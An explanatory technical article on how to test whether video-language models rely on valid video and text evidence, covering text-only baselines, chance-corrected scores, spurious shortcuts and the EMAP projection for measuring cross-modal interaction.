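# Checking whether multimodal models select valid features when they combine video and text

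## What the model selects, and when a selected feature is valid

A video-language model is a machine-learning system that takes video frames and text and produces an answer, a label or a score. People use these models to answer questions about films and home recordings, to find when something happens, and to sort clips by mood or intent. Each kind of input, such as video, text or audio, is called a modality. Even a short clip contains far more information than any one question needs, so the models keep or emphasise some of the input and drop or play down the rest. The part of the system that does this is called the selector. It can be learned in training or written by a programmer as a fixed rule. The predictor then turns the selected features into an answer.

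Test accuracy measures only whether a model's final answers are correct. A model can correctly answer a question about a kitchen scene because it used the frame showing the knife, or because most kitchen questions in the dataset have the same answer, and its score will be the same either way. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the model selects features and defining what makes a selected feature valid.

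### From frames and words to an answer

*VidToC* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for shrinking video input on a simple, common model design. Software samples frames from the video, say one per second. A vision encoder, a neural network that converts images into numbers, divides each frame into M patches and outputs a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Each position in the list is a feature channel. T frames therefore give N = T × M visual tokens. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. One minute of video at one frame per second can produce more than ten thousand visual tokens.

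Fusion is the step that combines features from different modalities. In this design it happens inside the language model, through attention. For a given token, the network computes how well it matches other tokens in the sequence, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix the tokens' contents. The word "knife" in a question can then take in information from patches that show a knife. Other designs keep the video apart from the words. In *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026), a model for live video, each frame yields a grid of about 40 × 40 patches, which the system averages down to a smaller grid. The language model then draws on that grid through cross-attention, in which tokens from one modality attend to tokens from another. *Dissecting Multimodality in VideoQA Transformer Models by Impairing Modality Fusion* (Rawal, Matyasko and colleagues, 2023) examines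 question-answering models that have separate encoders for video and text, a fusion module on top of them, and a final layer that picks the answer.

How a model combines video and text features limits what it can express. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, start from a weighted sum, z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features of the two modalities and training sets the weights w. In this sum, a smile shifts the result by the same amount whatever the speaker says. Adding a term, w₃(x₁ × x₂), makes the effect of the smile depend on the words. Large networks can form such products, but Liang and colleagues point out that a trained network does not necessarily do so.

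### Where selection happens

Selection starts before any network runs, because sampling frames at fixed intervals is already a crude form of selection. Xiao and colleagues cap the input at 32 frames by default, which for a ten-minute video means one frame about every 19 seconds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states that "no encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

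Some systems therefore use the question to choose frames. SeViLA and VideoTree, both included in the survey, rank frames or arrange them in a hierarchy for each query. Such selectors are hard to train because ordinary datasets pair questions with answers but don't label which frames show the answer. *Learning Question-Aware Keyframe Selection with Synthetic Supervision for Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a paradox: picking the right frames already requires much of the understanding that those frames are meant to make possible. A selector trained only on whether the final answer is correct is rewarded for any choice that leads to that answer, including frames irrelevant to the question and, in the worst case, a pattern of choices that itself encodes the answer.

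The model next discards tokens, either at the projector or between layers of the language model. Importance-based pruning keeps the tokens that score highest on some measure of relevance. FastV, for instance, keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the last word of the text. Diversity-based pruning keeps tokens that differ from one another. Xiao and colleagues compared both kinds with a rule that keeps tokens at fixed intervals, regardless of the question. They kept the same number of tokens with each method, about one in sixteen, and did not retrain the model. On VideoMME, a set of general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.19% with all its tokens, 54.07% with the fixed-interval rule, 51.70% with selection by text attention and 49.37% with selection by similarity to the text. On a task that requires finding when an event occurs, text attention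 did better than fixed intervals, with an average overlap of 28.68% with the correct stretch of video compared with 17.29%. A selector that ignores the question can therefore beat one that uses it when the questions apparently need little precision, so a decent score on such questions is poor evidence that the selector found the right material.

Softer forms of selection remove nothing outright. A gate multiplies the channels of one modality by weights computed from the other: z = x₁ ⊙ h(x₂), where ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication and h gives values between 0 and 1. If x₂ comes from the words, the words determine how much of each visual channel passes. Cross-attention weights whole tokens in a similar way. Other networks contain several parallel sub-networks, known as experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Keye-VL-1.5 similarly sends frames with large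 visual changes along a high-resolution path. Frames on the other path still reach the predictor, but small print in them may be lost.

The positions of the tokens that survive pruning also don't show exactly what information the predictor received. The encoder and the language model both mix information between tokens, so by the time a pruning step deletes a patch, other tokens may hold part of its content.

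### Evidence, dependence and stability

A feature can be a frame, a token, a channel, or a property that these encode, such as a flat expression. Deciding whether a selected feature is valid means answering three questions, which need different tests.

- **Evidence.** Does the feature carry information that bears on the answer? This concerns the clip and the task, and a person can often settle it without running the model, by marking the seconds in which the knife is visible.
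- **Dependence.** Does the model's output change when the feature changes? A selector can pass on exactly the right frame and the predictor can ignore it.
- **Stability.** Does the link between feature and answer survive when somebody breaks the accidental correlations in the data?

A feature is valid if its link to the answer comes from the task itself and still holds after such a break. A model uses the feature validly if its output depends on the feature through that link.

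Whether a feature is valid depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where some of the features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that relevant set is spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water in the real world, so a larger sample will not remove the correlation with the background. If the photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how someone gathered the data, and better sampling would remove it. Both correlations are spurious when the task is to classify by the bird's own characteristics. If the task is instead to classify by habitat, the background becomes the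 relevant feature and the bird's shape becomes the spurious one.

### Sarcasm as a test case

Sorting features into relevant and irrelevant ones is still too coarse when the answer depends on a combination of features. In an invented data set, for example, a clip is sarcastic when the speaker's face and words disagree, as in praise with a flat face or a complaint with a smile.

| Face | Words | Correct label | Clips per 100, 20% smiling | Clips per 100, 80% smiling | Rule "praise means sarcastic" |
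|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Praise | Sarcastic | 40 | 10 | Right |
| Smile | Praise | Sincere | 10 | 40 | Wrong |
| Flat | Complaint | Sincere | 40 | 10 | Right |
| Smile | Complaint | Sarcastic | 10 | 40 | Wrong |

A model that uses only the words, labeling praise sarcastic and complaints sincere, is right on every clip with a flat face and no others, so its accuracy equals the share of flat faces. It scores 80% on the first collection and 20% on the second, where 80% of the faces are smiling. A model that compares face and words scores 100% on both. The collections differ only in the share of smiling faces. In each, half the clips contain praise and half are sarcastic.

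The words carry evidence, since nobody could judge these clips without them, and the model's output depends on them entirely. But the link from praise to sarcasm is not stable, because it reverses. The model would still pass a check that tested only whether the selector had picked relevant tokens.

By contrast, the face carries evidence that the model's output does not depend on at all. By itself, the face does not predict sarcasm, because 40 flat-faced clips are sarcastic and 40 are sincere, and the smiling clips split 10 and 10. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that features can be uninformative one at a time but informative together. A selector that ranked features by their separate correlation with the label would discard the face. No sum of a face score and a words score can get all four rows right, which is why the additive projection, a calculation that reduces a model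 to such a sum, is useful as a test.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a finer distinction by asking whether a feature is necessary for a label, sufficient for it, or both. When the speaker's face is flat, praise is necessary for sarcasm, because replacing it with a complaint flips the label. Praise is not sufficient in general, because praise with a smile is sincere. The paper's strict definition counts a feature as non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context, but the paper acknowledges that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any feature. Neither the words nor the face alone would meet that definition, although together they determine the label of every clip. It seems better to ask whether the relation that the model uses is stable, and here that relation should be the agreement between face and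 words.

### A correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

The correlation between praise and sarcasm in the first collection is a property of the data set, so it exists whichever of the two models is trained on it. A shortcut, in the strict sense, is a decision rule, learned by a model, that works on the training distribution because of an accidental correlation and fails when that correlation changes. People who speak of "shortcuts in a data set" mean correlations from which a model could learn such a rule.

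In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed that an image classifier can score almost perfectly on held-out images whether or not it relies on a spurious feature. They stacked two small pictures into one image and trained a standard classifier, ResNet-18, to separate two classes. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the intended cue. The upper picture matched the label perfectly in training but counted as spurious. When the upper picture was an airplane or a car, which the network finds harder to learn than clothing, accuracy was 99.12% on ordinary held-out images and 98.95% with the upper half blanked out. When it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to learn than clothing, accuracy was 99.95% on ordinary held-out images but fell to 50.75%, about chance, with the upper half blanked out.

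These are small still images with an artificially perfect correlation, and a half-blank image is unusual input. But the network with the airplanes still classified half-blank images well, so blanking alone does not explain the collapse. In another pairing, with a white patch revealing the label, accuracy after blanking averaged 68.78%, with a spread of 20 points over four runs. Apparently, networks with the same architecture and data can learn different cues.

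Ease of learning seems to be a large part of the explanation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily the model can extract it, which it calls availability, and finds that deeper models are more biased towards shortcuts. In the sarcasm data, the model receives the words as tokens, while a facial expression is spread over patches and frames. The model could well select a cue that is easy to extract and right 80% of the time, even if comparing the words with the expression would always give the right answer.

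Auditing a data set can show which correlations are available to a model, but not which ones it uses. Rawal and colleagues reach this conclusion for video question answering and analyse the data set and model together. A finding about one model also cannot be assumed to hold for another. Murali and colleagues describe images in which only the position of a white patch indicates the label. A network that is sensitive to position learns to use this cue, but one that treats patches as an unordered set cannot.

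### When one modality is enough

A model can rely on a single modality and still use valid evidence. *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the video shows a woman bleeding and a subtitle contains the words "stitch me up". One can reasonably infer from the subtitle that she is bleeding, and that inference is part of the task, so a model that answers from the subtitle has used good evidence. Detecting sarcasm from words alone is different because the words do not contain the answer.

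How a model can answer correctly from text alone depends on what text the benchmark supplies. According to *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (2026), Video-MME supplies video with audio and transcripts or subtitles, LongVideoBench supplies video with transcripts or subtitles, and MVBench and EgoSchema supply only video. A correct text-only answer may rest on dialogue in the first two benchmarks, but in the other two it can come only from the wording of the question and its options, general knowledge, or luck.

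Questions within one data set also differ in the modality they need. For TVQA, a collection of questions about television clips, *Modality Shifting Attention Network for Multi-modal Video Question Answering* (2020) describes a model that weights video and subtitles according to the question. Its developers labelled about 5,000 questions by the modality each required. Accuracy was 86% on questions that required subtitles and lower on those that required video, a difference that an overall average does not show.

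When video and subtitles each contain enough to answer a question, it is hard to tell which one a model relies on. Park and colleagues score the importance of video for a question as correctness with both inputs minus correctness with subtitles alone (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and score subtitles the same way against video alone. Both scores are zero whether the model is right with every input or wrong with every input. Of 1,019 TVQA questions, GPT-4 Turbo got 35.1% right with every input and 7.0% wrong with every input. Subtitles were decisive for 22.0% and video for 33.9%, and only 2.1% required both. Human accuracy on TVQA is 61.96% from video, 73.03% from subtitles and 89.41% from both. The higher accuracy with both doesn't prove that people combine them, because a person could answer some questions from the dialogue alone and others from the picture alone.

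These shares are rough. None of the three conditions behind them withheld both inputs, so some of the 35.1% may be questions that can be answered from their wording alone, which would not show redundancy between video and subtitles. The researchers also split long clips into segments and counted an answer as correct if any segment produced it, which raised the chance of a correct guess. GPT-4 Turbo also missed visual details that people caught, which has the opposite effect. The finding that few questions need both inputs looks more reliable, because a small study with four participants found none among the questions on which all four agreed.

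When a question is redundant, removing either the subtitle or the picture leaves the answer unchanged, but models that work differently can produce this result. One model may follow the subtitle and use the picture only when there is no subtitle, while another may do the reverse. Both give the same answer on every such clip, whether it is intact or missing one input. Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among its inputs, can also be the same for both models. Their answers differ only when the subtitle and the picture support different answers.

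## How much can be answered from one input alone

Withholding an input shows how many questions a model can answer without it, and anyone who can query the model can run this check. A model's accuracy from the text alone is called its blind accuracy.

### Scoring the same questions five ways

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran this check on six multiple-choice video benchmarks with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which takes video directly. The check has five steps, all using the same questions.

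1. Score the full model with the video, the question and the answer options.
2. Withhold the video and keep the question and options.
3. Supply a video of the same length with black frames and no sound. This keeps the usual form of the input but removes its content.
4. Restore the video and withhold the question. Piercy and colleagues hid the options too and told the model to reply with a single letter, so their version measures only whether the model profits from favouring certain letters. A tester who wants to know whether the video and options suffice together should leave the options visible.
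5. Answer the questions with simple rules that use no model. Piercy and colleagues tried five: pick the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest, the shortest, the one least like the others, or the one most like them.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Chance is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions. The last column corrects the blind accuracy for chance.

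| Benchmark | Chance | Best rule | No question or options | No video | Black video | Full | Above-chance accuracy kept without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 | 45% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 37.7 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 | 26% |
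| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 | 12% |

Without the video, Gemini beat both chance and the best rule on every benchmark. The rule scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of the five rules for each benchmark after seeing the results. Even so, they show that some questions can be answered without the video or knowledge of the world.

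Black video gave nearly the same accuracy as no video. The largest difference was 4.1 points, on QBench-Video, whose questions are about picture quality. The black screen may have affected those answers because it has a picture quality of its own.

The scoring program can badly distort a model's score without video. In one no-video run, the model's answers scored 17.3% with QBench-Video's released scorer, far below chance, but the same answers scored 50.8% with a more permissive scorer. The model had written 562 of its 868 answers as a letter in parentheses, a format the released scorer rejects. A no-video score well below chance is therefore a reason to read the raw answers before concluding that the questions need video.

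### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses on every question still gets some right, so the ratio of blind to full accuracy overstates what the text supplies. The correction subtracts chance from both:

share kept = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)

For EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint, this gives (47.6 − 20.0) / (80.6 − 20.0) = 27.6 / 60.6, or about 45%. For Perception Test it gives (37.8 − 31.6) / (82.6 − 31.6) = 6.2 / 51.0, or about 12%. Without the correction, the ratios are 59% and 46%, and the two benchmarks look fairly similar. Across all six benchmarks, the correction lowers the average from 51% to 29%.

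Repeating the no-video run changes the share only slightly. Five runs on EgoSchema ranged from 46.4% to 49.0%, which would put the share between about 44% and 48%. Errors in the answer key also seem to matter little. When annotators rechecked LVBench, they changed the answer key for 313 of 1,530 questions, but Gemini's blind accuracy on those 1,530 rose only from 40.7% to 41.8% and its full accuracy from 84.1% to 84.9%.

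A model that can answer a question correctly from text alone may still use the video when it has it, so the share kept is not the fraction of correct answers that the model reached without using the video. For example, one NExT-QA question asks how a girl picks up cooked food. Gemini correctly answered "with tongs" when it had only the text, but adding the video changed its answer to "with her hands".

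### Clues in the answer options

Some of the blind accuracy comes from how people or programs wrote the options. One EgoSchema question mentions a clay mould, and only one of its five options mentions one. Another asks for two materials used to stir paint, and only one option lists two. Gemini answered both correctly without the video.

Removing the options removes such clues but makes the answers harder to grade. With the video, Gemini scored 80.6% on EgoSchema when it could see the options. When it had to write its own answers, it scored 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which of two language models judged them. A third procedure, in which a language model matched each written answer to the nearest option, gave 73.9%, so most of the apparent drop on EgoSchema came from grading. On LVBench, matching gave 67.7%, compared with 84.1% with options, although the researchers counted as wrong the 12.6%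 of answers for which the matcher found no suitable option. Piercy and colleagues did not score written answers without the video, so their results don't show how far blind accuracy would fall without the options.

Answer options can also affect selection. Some systems answer a video question as agents, in which a language model repeatedly calls tools that search the video or inspect frames before answering. An agent that can see the options might search for evidence about each one, which is easier than finding the answer unaided. Piercy and colleagues tested this with a method they call Option-Delayed Replay. The agent first works through the question without options, and the researchers save its messages and tool results at every step. They then restart it with the options revealed, either from halfway through the search, when it can still look for evidence, or from after the last step,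 when it can only choose an answer. They compare these runs with an ordinary one, in which the agent sees the options from the start.

They applied the method to three agents: Deep Video Discovery, which searches captions of the video; Active Video Perception, which works without captions; and Gaia, a proprietary system whose workings they do not disclose. Across the 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy with the options revealed only at the last step was within 3.4 points of the ordinary run. On EgoSchema, Gaia scored 80.8% with the options at the last step and 81.0% with them throughout. Revealing the options halfway raised clip searches from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions and lowered frame inspections from 76.2% to 70.2%, but the agent did not move to different parts of the video.

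The options appear to help mainly when the agent chooses its answer, not while it looks for evidence. For Gaia, revealing the options at the last step recovered 79–100% of the difference between multiple-choice and written answers, but that range depends on how strictly the judge marks written answers. It widens to 33–100% if the cutoff is 50 out of 100 instead of 80.

A good replay score also doesn't establish that the search found the evidence, because an agent that searched badly could still use the wording of the options to choose an answer at the last step. Gaia, the only one of the three agents that the researchers ran without video, scored 44.4% on EgoSchema from the text alone. The replay score should therefore be read alongside the blind (text-only) score.

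### Comparing models question by question

Two models with the same accuracy can depend on the video to very different degrees. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, gave twenty models 600 questions from Video-MME, once with the original video and once with a black screen. Lee defines the Visual Dependency Gap for each question as the model's score with the video (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus its score with the black screen. The average gap equals the difference between the two accuracies.

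Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B, for example, scored 51.4% and 51.3% with the video, and 40.7% and 29.5% with a black screen. Chance is 25% with four options, so Qwen3-VL-8B kept about 59% of its above-chance accuracy and InternVL2-2B kept about 17%. In the most extreme case, Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% with the video and 41.5% without it.

The chance-corrected share is unreliable when full accuracy is near chance. A compressed version of InternVL2-76B scored 30.8% with video and 35.7% on a black screen, which gives a share of 184%. Lee suspects that the compression damaged the model's visual processing. In such cases, the two accuracies are more informative than the share.

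On Video-MME, 31% of questions were answered correctly only with the video, 30% with either the video or a black screen, 32% with neither, and the rest only with the black screen. Lee describes 70% of the questions as answerable regardless of visual input, but that figure includes the 32%, which nobody has shown to be answerable. The 30% is a better estimate of what the text can supply, though some of those answers must be lucky guesses.

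Which questions need video also depends on the model. Only 10.3% of the questions were ones that all three of Lee's main models answered correctly with the video and incorrectly without it. The models agreed more closely on which types of question need video. Their gaps were 38 to 46 points on questions about visible attributes and 0 to 9 points on temporal-reasoning questions, though another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a gap of 26 points on temporal reasoning.

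To compare two models, Lee uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With the video, only InternVL2-8B was right on 58 MVBench questions, and only Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 28, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). With a black screen instead, the test found no reliable difference (p = 0.53), which suggests that InternVL2's advantage came from the video. However, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. On Video-MME, the two models differed reliably only with the black screen, but that pattern appeared in just half of the resampled data sets.

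Lee also compares two kinds of MVBench question to test whether models succeed without the video because some answer letters are correct more often than others. When shown a black screen, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 86% on questions about scene transitions but 28% on questions about changes of state. A was the correct answer to 44% of the state-change questions and 36% of the scene-transition questions. A preference for A would have helped more on the state-change questions, so the higher score on scene transitions probably comes from the wording.

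### Measuring more than one input

A blind run tests only the video. Park and colleagues test each modality in turn with the Modality Importance Score, the comparison behind their TVQA results. A modality's score is the average correctness over all combinations that contain it and at least one other modality, minus the average over all combinations without it. A negative score means adding the modality lowered correctness, as when a model answers correctly from subtitles alone but incorrectly when it also has the video.

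The definition works for any number of modalities, but the scores depend on how many there are. Suppose either the video or the subtitles are enough to answer a question. With only those two inputs, the video's score is 1 − 1 = 0. With a useless soundtrack as a third input, every combination of the video and at least one other input gives the right answer, while only two of the three combinations without the video do. The video's score becomes 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, although its relation to the answer has not changed. Scores from data sets with different numbers of inputs are therefore not directly comparable.

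Park and colleagues computed scores with GPT-4 Turbo for two more data sets. In LifeQA, a set of questions about everyday YouTube videos, the model answered 36.3% of 372 questions correctly with every input, and 2.4% required both video and transcript. In AVQA, whose creators intended most questions to need both sight and sound, it answered 78.5% of 796 questions correctly with every input, and only 0.6% required both. The AVQA figure needs some caution because the researchers replaced the sound with a written label such as "civil defense siren", which may state the answer more plainly than the sound would. As with TVQA, some of these questions may be answerable from their wording alone.

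People's impressions of which input a question needs can't replace the test. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 41% of the LifeQA questions that annotators had labelled as depending on sound, whichever input it had. The score does predict how other models behave. When Park and colleagues gave four models the wrong subtitles for TVQA questions that depended on subtitles, average accuracy fell from 85.9% to 34.2%, but with the wrong video it fell only to 84.2%.

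### Patterns a model could learn from the test

Blind accuracy measures what a model can already do without the video, so it can miss patterns that another model would learn in training. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers look for these patterns before releasing a benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been tested on a model that did not train on it. The increase in accuracy over the same model before training estimates how much of the benchmark follows learnable patterns in its text.

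| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (images, chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (images, requires specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

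The researchers calculated the gains before rounding. Programs generated the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, and counting the answers makes the patterns easy to see. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test, because training data from the same generator contains them too. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The model gained 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so the higher test score is poor evidence of better vision. Removing 54% of the test questions, chosen for their predictable answers, lowered the trained model's score to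 48.7 with video and 32.0 without. The difference between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's text added almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training, but that knowledge could include the benchmark itself. The same uncertainty applies to an LVBench question that Gemini answered without the video, which asks what floor Shibuya Sky is on. Gemini could have learned this from a guidebook or from a copy of the question and its answer, and blind accuracy would be the same in either case. Shuffling the options can expose a model that memorised answer letters. It changed Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.3 points in Piercy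 and colleagues' tests, but a model that memorised the words of the answer would also pass. Piercy and colleagues therefore do not claim contamination.

A small gain from training on the test text is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find patterns that this one missed. Related questions can also end up in different parts of the data split, which may inflate the gain. When Brown and colleagues kept all VSI-Bench questions about one scene together, the gain fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points. A text-only test cannot detect a shortcut that uses the picture, such as a background that happens to match the answer.

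### When text alone is a shortcut

Success with text alone points to a shortcut only if the link between text and answer also fails when accidental correlations change. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested both conditions on multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions. Developers use these scores to train other models to give answers that people prefer. The experiments used still images, but the same design would work for video.

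Each example contains an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model is correct if it gives the preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Li and colleagues trained models on three data sets, removing the images during training, testing, both or neither. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out examples from the same data set the model was trained on.

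| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Image and text | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Text only | Image and text | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Image and text | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The second row shows that text is almost sufficient within each data set. In the last row, models that had images throughout training lost only 2.8 points on average when the images were removed. The text might contain valid evidence about which answer is better, so neither result shows that the models' rule is wrong.

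The main evidence against the image-and-text models comes from tests on other data sets. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the two data sets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID was perfect on its own data but scored 47.8% on one of the other sets, slightly below chance. The text-only models also transferred poorly. POVID's creators had made rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, which often left descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to reject such descriptions without checking them against the image. Answer length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths.

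Accuracy can drop on new data for other reasons, so Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into examples the text-only model got right and examples it got wrong, then scored the image-and-text model on each group. On average, the image-and-text model was 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that the two models use similar rules, although some of the difference could arise because certain examples are hard for any model.

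Changing the training gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues used a text-only model to find training examples where text alone failed, and gave those examples more weight when training the image-and-text model. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that reliance on text contributed to the original failures.

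## Whether the model combines video and text

A model that loses accuracy when either the video or the text is missing must use both, but it might not combine them. It could score the video and the text separately, then add the scores. No such sum gets every clip in the sarcasm example right. The cross-modal interaction is the part of a model's output that no sum of a video-only term and a text-only term can reproduce.

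### Removing the interaction from the output

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) introduces the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), which removes the interaction between video and text from a trained model's scores to check whether accuracy falls. EMAP needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, only the score f(v, t) that the model gives each label for video v and text t. For a test set of N clips, the tester does the following:

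1. Run the model on every pairing of a video with a text, including those that do not belong together. This takes N² runs.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the videos. For each video, average the scores over all the texts.
3. Average all N² scores to get the grand mean.
4. Replace each clip's score with its text average plus its video average, minus the grand mean.

projection(v, t) = mean of f(v, ·) over texts + mean of f(·, t) over videos − grand mean

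Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a video term and a text term has a lower squared error against the model's scores over all N² pairings.

In the first sarcasm collection, 80 of 100 faces are flat. A model that always follows the correct rule, with +1 for sarcastic and −1 for sincere, gives praise +1 with each of the 80 flat faces and −1 with each of the 20 smiles, an average of +0.6 across all 100 videos. A complaint averages −0.6. Each video is paired with 50 texts that contain praise and 50 that contain complaints, so its average is 0, and so is the grand mean. The projection is therefore +0.6 for praise and −0.6 for a complaint, whatever the face. It labels all praise sarcastic and all complaints sincere, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. A model that used only the words would score 80% both before and after the projection.

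The 20-point drop is larger than the value of the interaction, because a different sum is more accurate on these clips. That sum gives praise +1, a complaint −1, a flat face 0 and a smile −2, and labels a clip sarcastic if the total is positive. It misclassifies only the ten smiling complaints, so its accuracy is 90%. EMAP finds the sum closest to the model's scores, which need not be the most accurate one. Hessel and Lee recommend also training the strongest possible additive model and reporting its accuracy next to the projection's.

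Even if accuracy does not fall, the task may still require both modalities. Finding flat-faced praise, for example, would require both the face and the words, yet the sum above gets every clip right. Hessel and Lee count 16 possible rules for combining one yes-or-no feature from each modality, and a sum can reproduce 14 of them. The other two depend only on whether the features agree, and the sarcasm rule is one of these. With three features per modality, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random rules and found none that a sum could reproduce exactly.

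### What the projection found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on LXMERT, a network with attention between image and text. They used two sets of questions about still images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, which their creators had balanced to require both modalities. EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so LXMERT combined the inputs but also used some information from each separately.

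They then tested models on seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. The tasks included identifying the intent behind an Instagram post, predicting which of two Reddit posts was more popular and judging the sentiment of a tweet. On six of the seven, the projection performed about as well as the best model. In one sentiment task, a linear model, which can only add features, scored 76.1%, while a model that can also multiply them scored 80.9%. The second model's projection scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from better use of the image or the text by itself rather than from cross-modal interaction. The exception was a task about how a tweet's image relates to its text, where the projection lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 53.4 to 51.0.

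On the other six tasks, the best model and its projection agreed on the most likely label more than 95% of the time. Retraining a model from a different random starting point gave 96% agreement, so removing the interaction changed the predictions about as much as retraining did.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern particular models from 2020. They also leave open whether the models failed to learn useful interactions or the data contained few to learn. Few of the television questions in TVQA need more than one modality, as *Read, Look or Listen?* (2023) also found. One question asks what a character does after saying she has had only six drinks. The correct option was the only one describing something that happens in the clip, so a model could choose it without knowing what she said or when. Crowd workers sometimes rewrote the wrong options to create questions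 that did need several modalities. A model tested on the original questions could show no interaction because the questions didn't require one.

### Cost and implausible pairings

The number of runs grows with the square of the test set's size, so 500 clips require 250,000 runs. Hessel and Lee averaged their VQA 2.0 and GQA results over 15 random samples of 500 examples, or 3.75 million runs for each data set. If the model has separate encoders, a tester can encode each video and text once and reuse the results, but the fusion step must still run for every pairing.

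Most of the pairings are also implausible. With 500 clips, only 500 of the 250,000 pairings are real. A question about what a woman puts in a pan may be paired with a video of a football match, and the model's scores for such inputs may be erratic. Averaging only over videos that could plausibly accompany the text would avoid this, but it could attribute effects of the video to the text. If smiles nearly always came with praise, for example, the average for praise would include the effect of the smile. Hessel and Lee therefore average over all videos, following earlier statistical work.

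EMAP also needs labels that mean the same thing for every clip. In a multiple-choice test, option A is different for each question, so a video's average score for "A" over hundreds of unrelated questions means almost nothing. The method works for classifying sarcasm or sentiment, and for answering questions from a fixed list, such as the 3,100 candidate answers LXMERT chose from on VQA 2.0.

Comparing each clip's label before and after projection shows where the interaction changed the decision. In the sarcasm example, it changed the decision for the 20 smiling clips. Shapley interaction scores estimate how particular frames and words interact within a single decision.

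### Averaging the attention

EMAP cannot show where in the network the model combines its inputs. Rawal and colleagues examine the fusion module directly with QUAG (quadrant averaging). Attention weights form a table with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token it can draw on. Sorting the rows and columns by modality divides the table into four quadrants: video tokens drawing on video, video on text, text on video, and text on text. Within a quadrant, QUAG replaces the weights in each row with their average.

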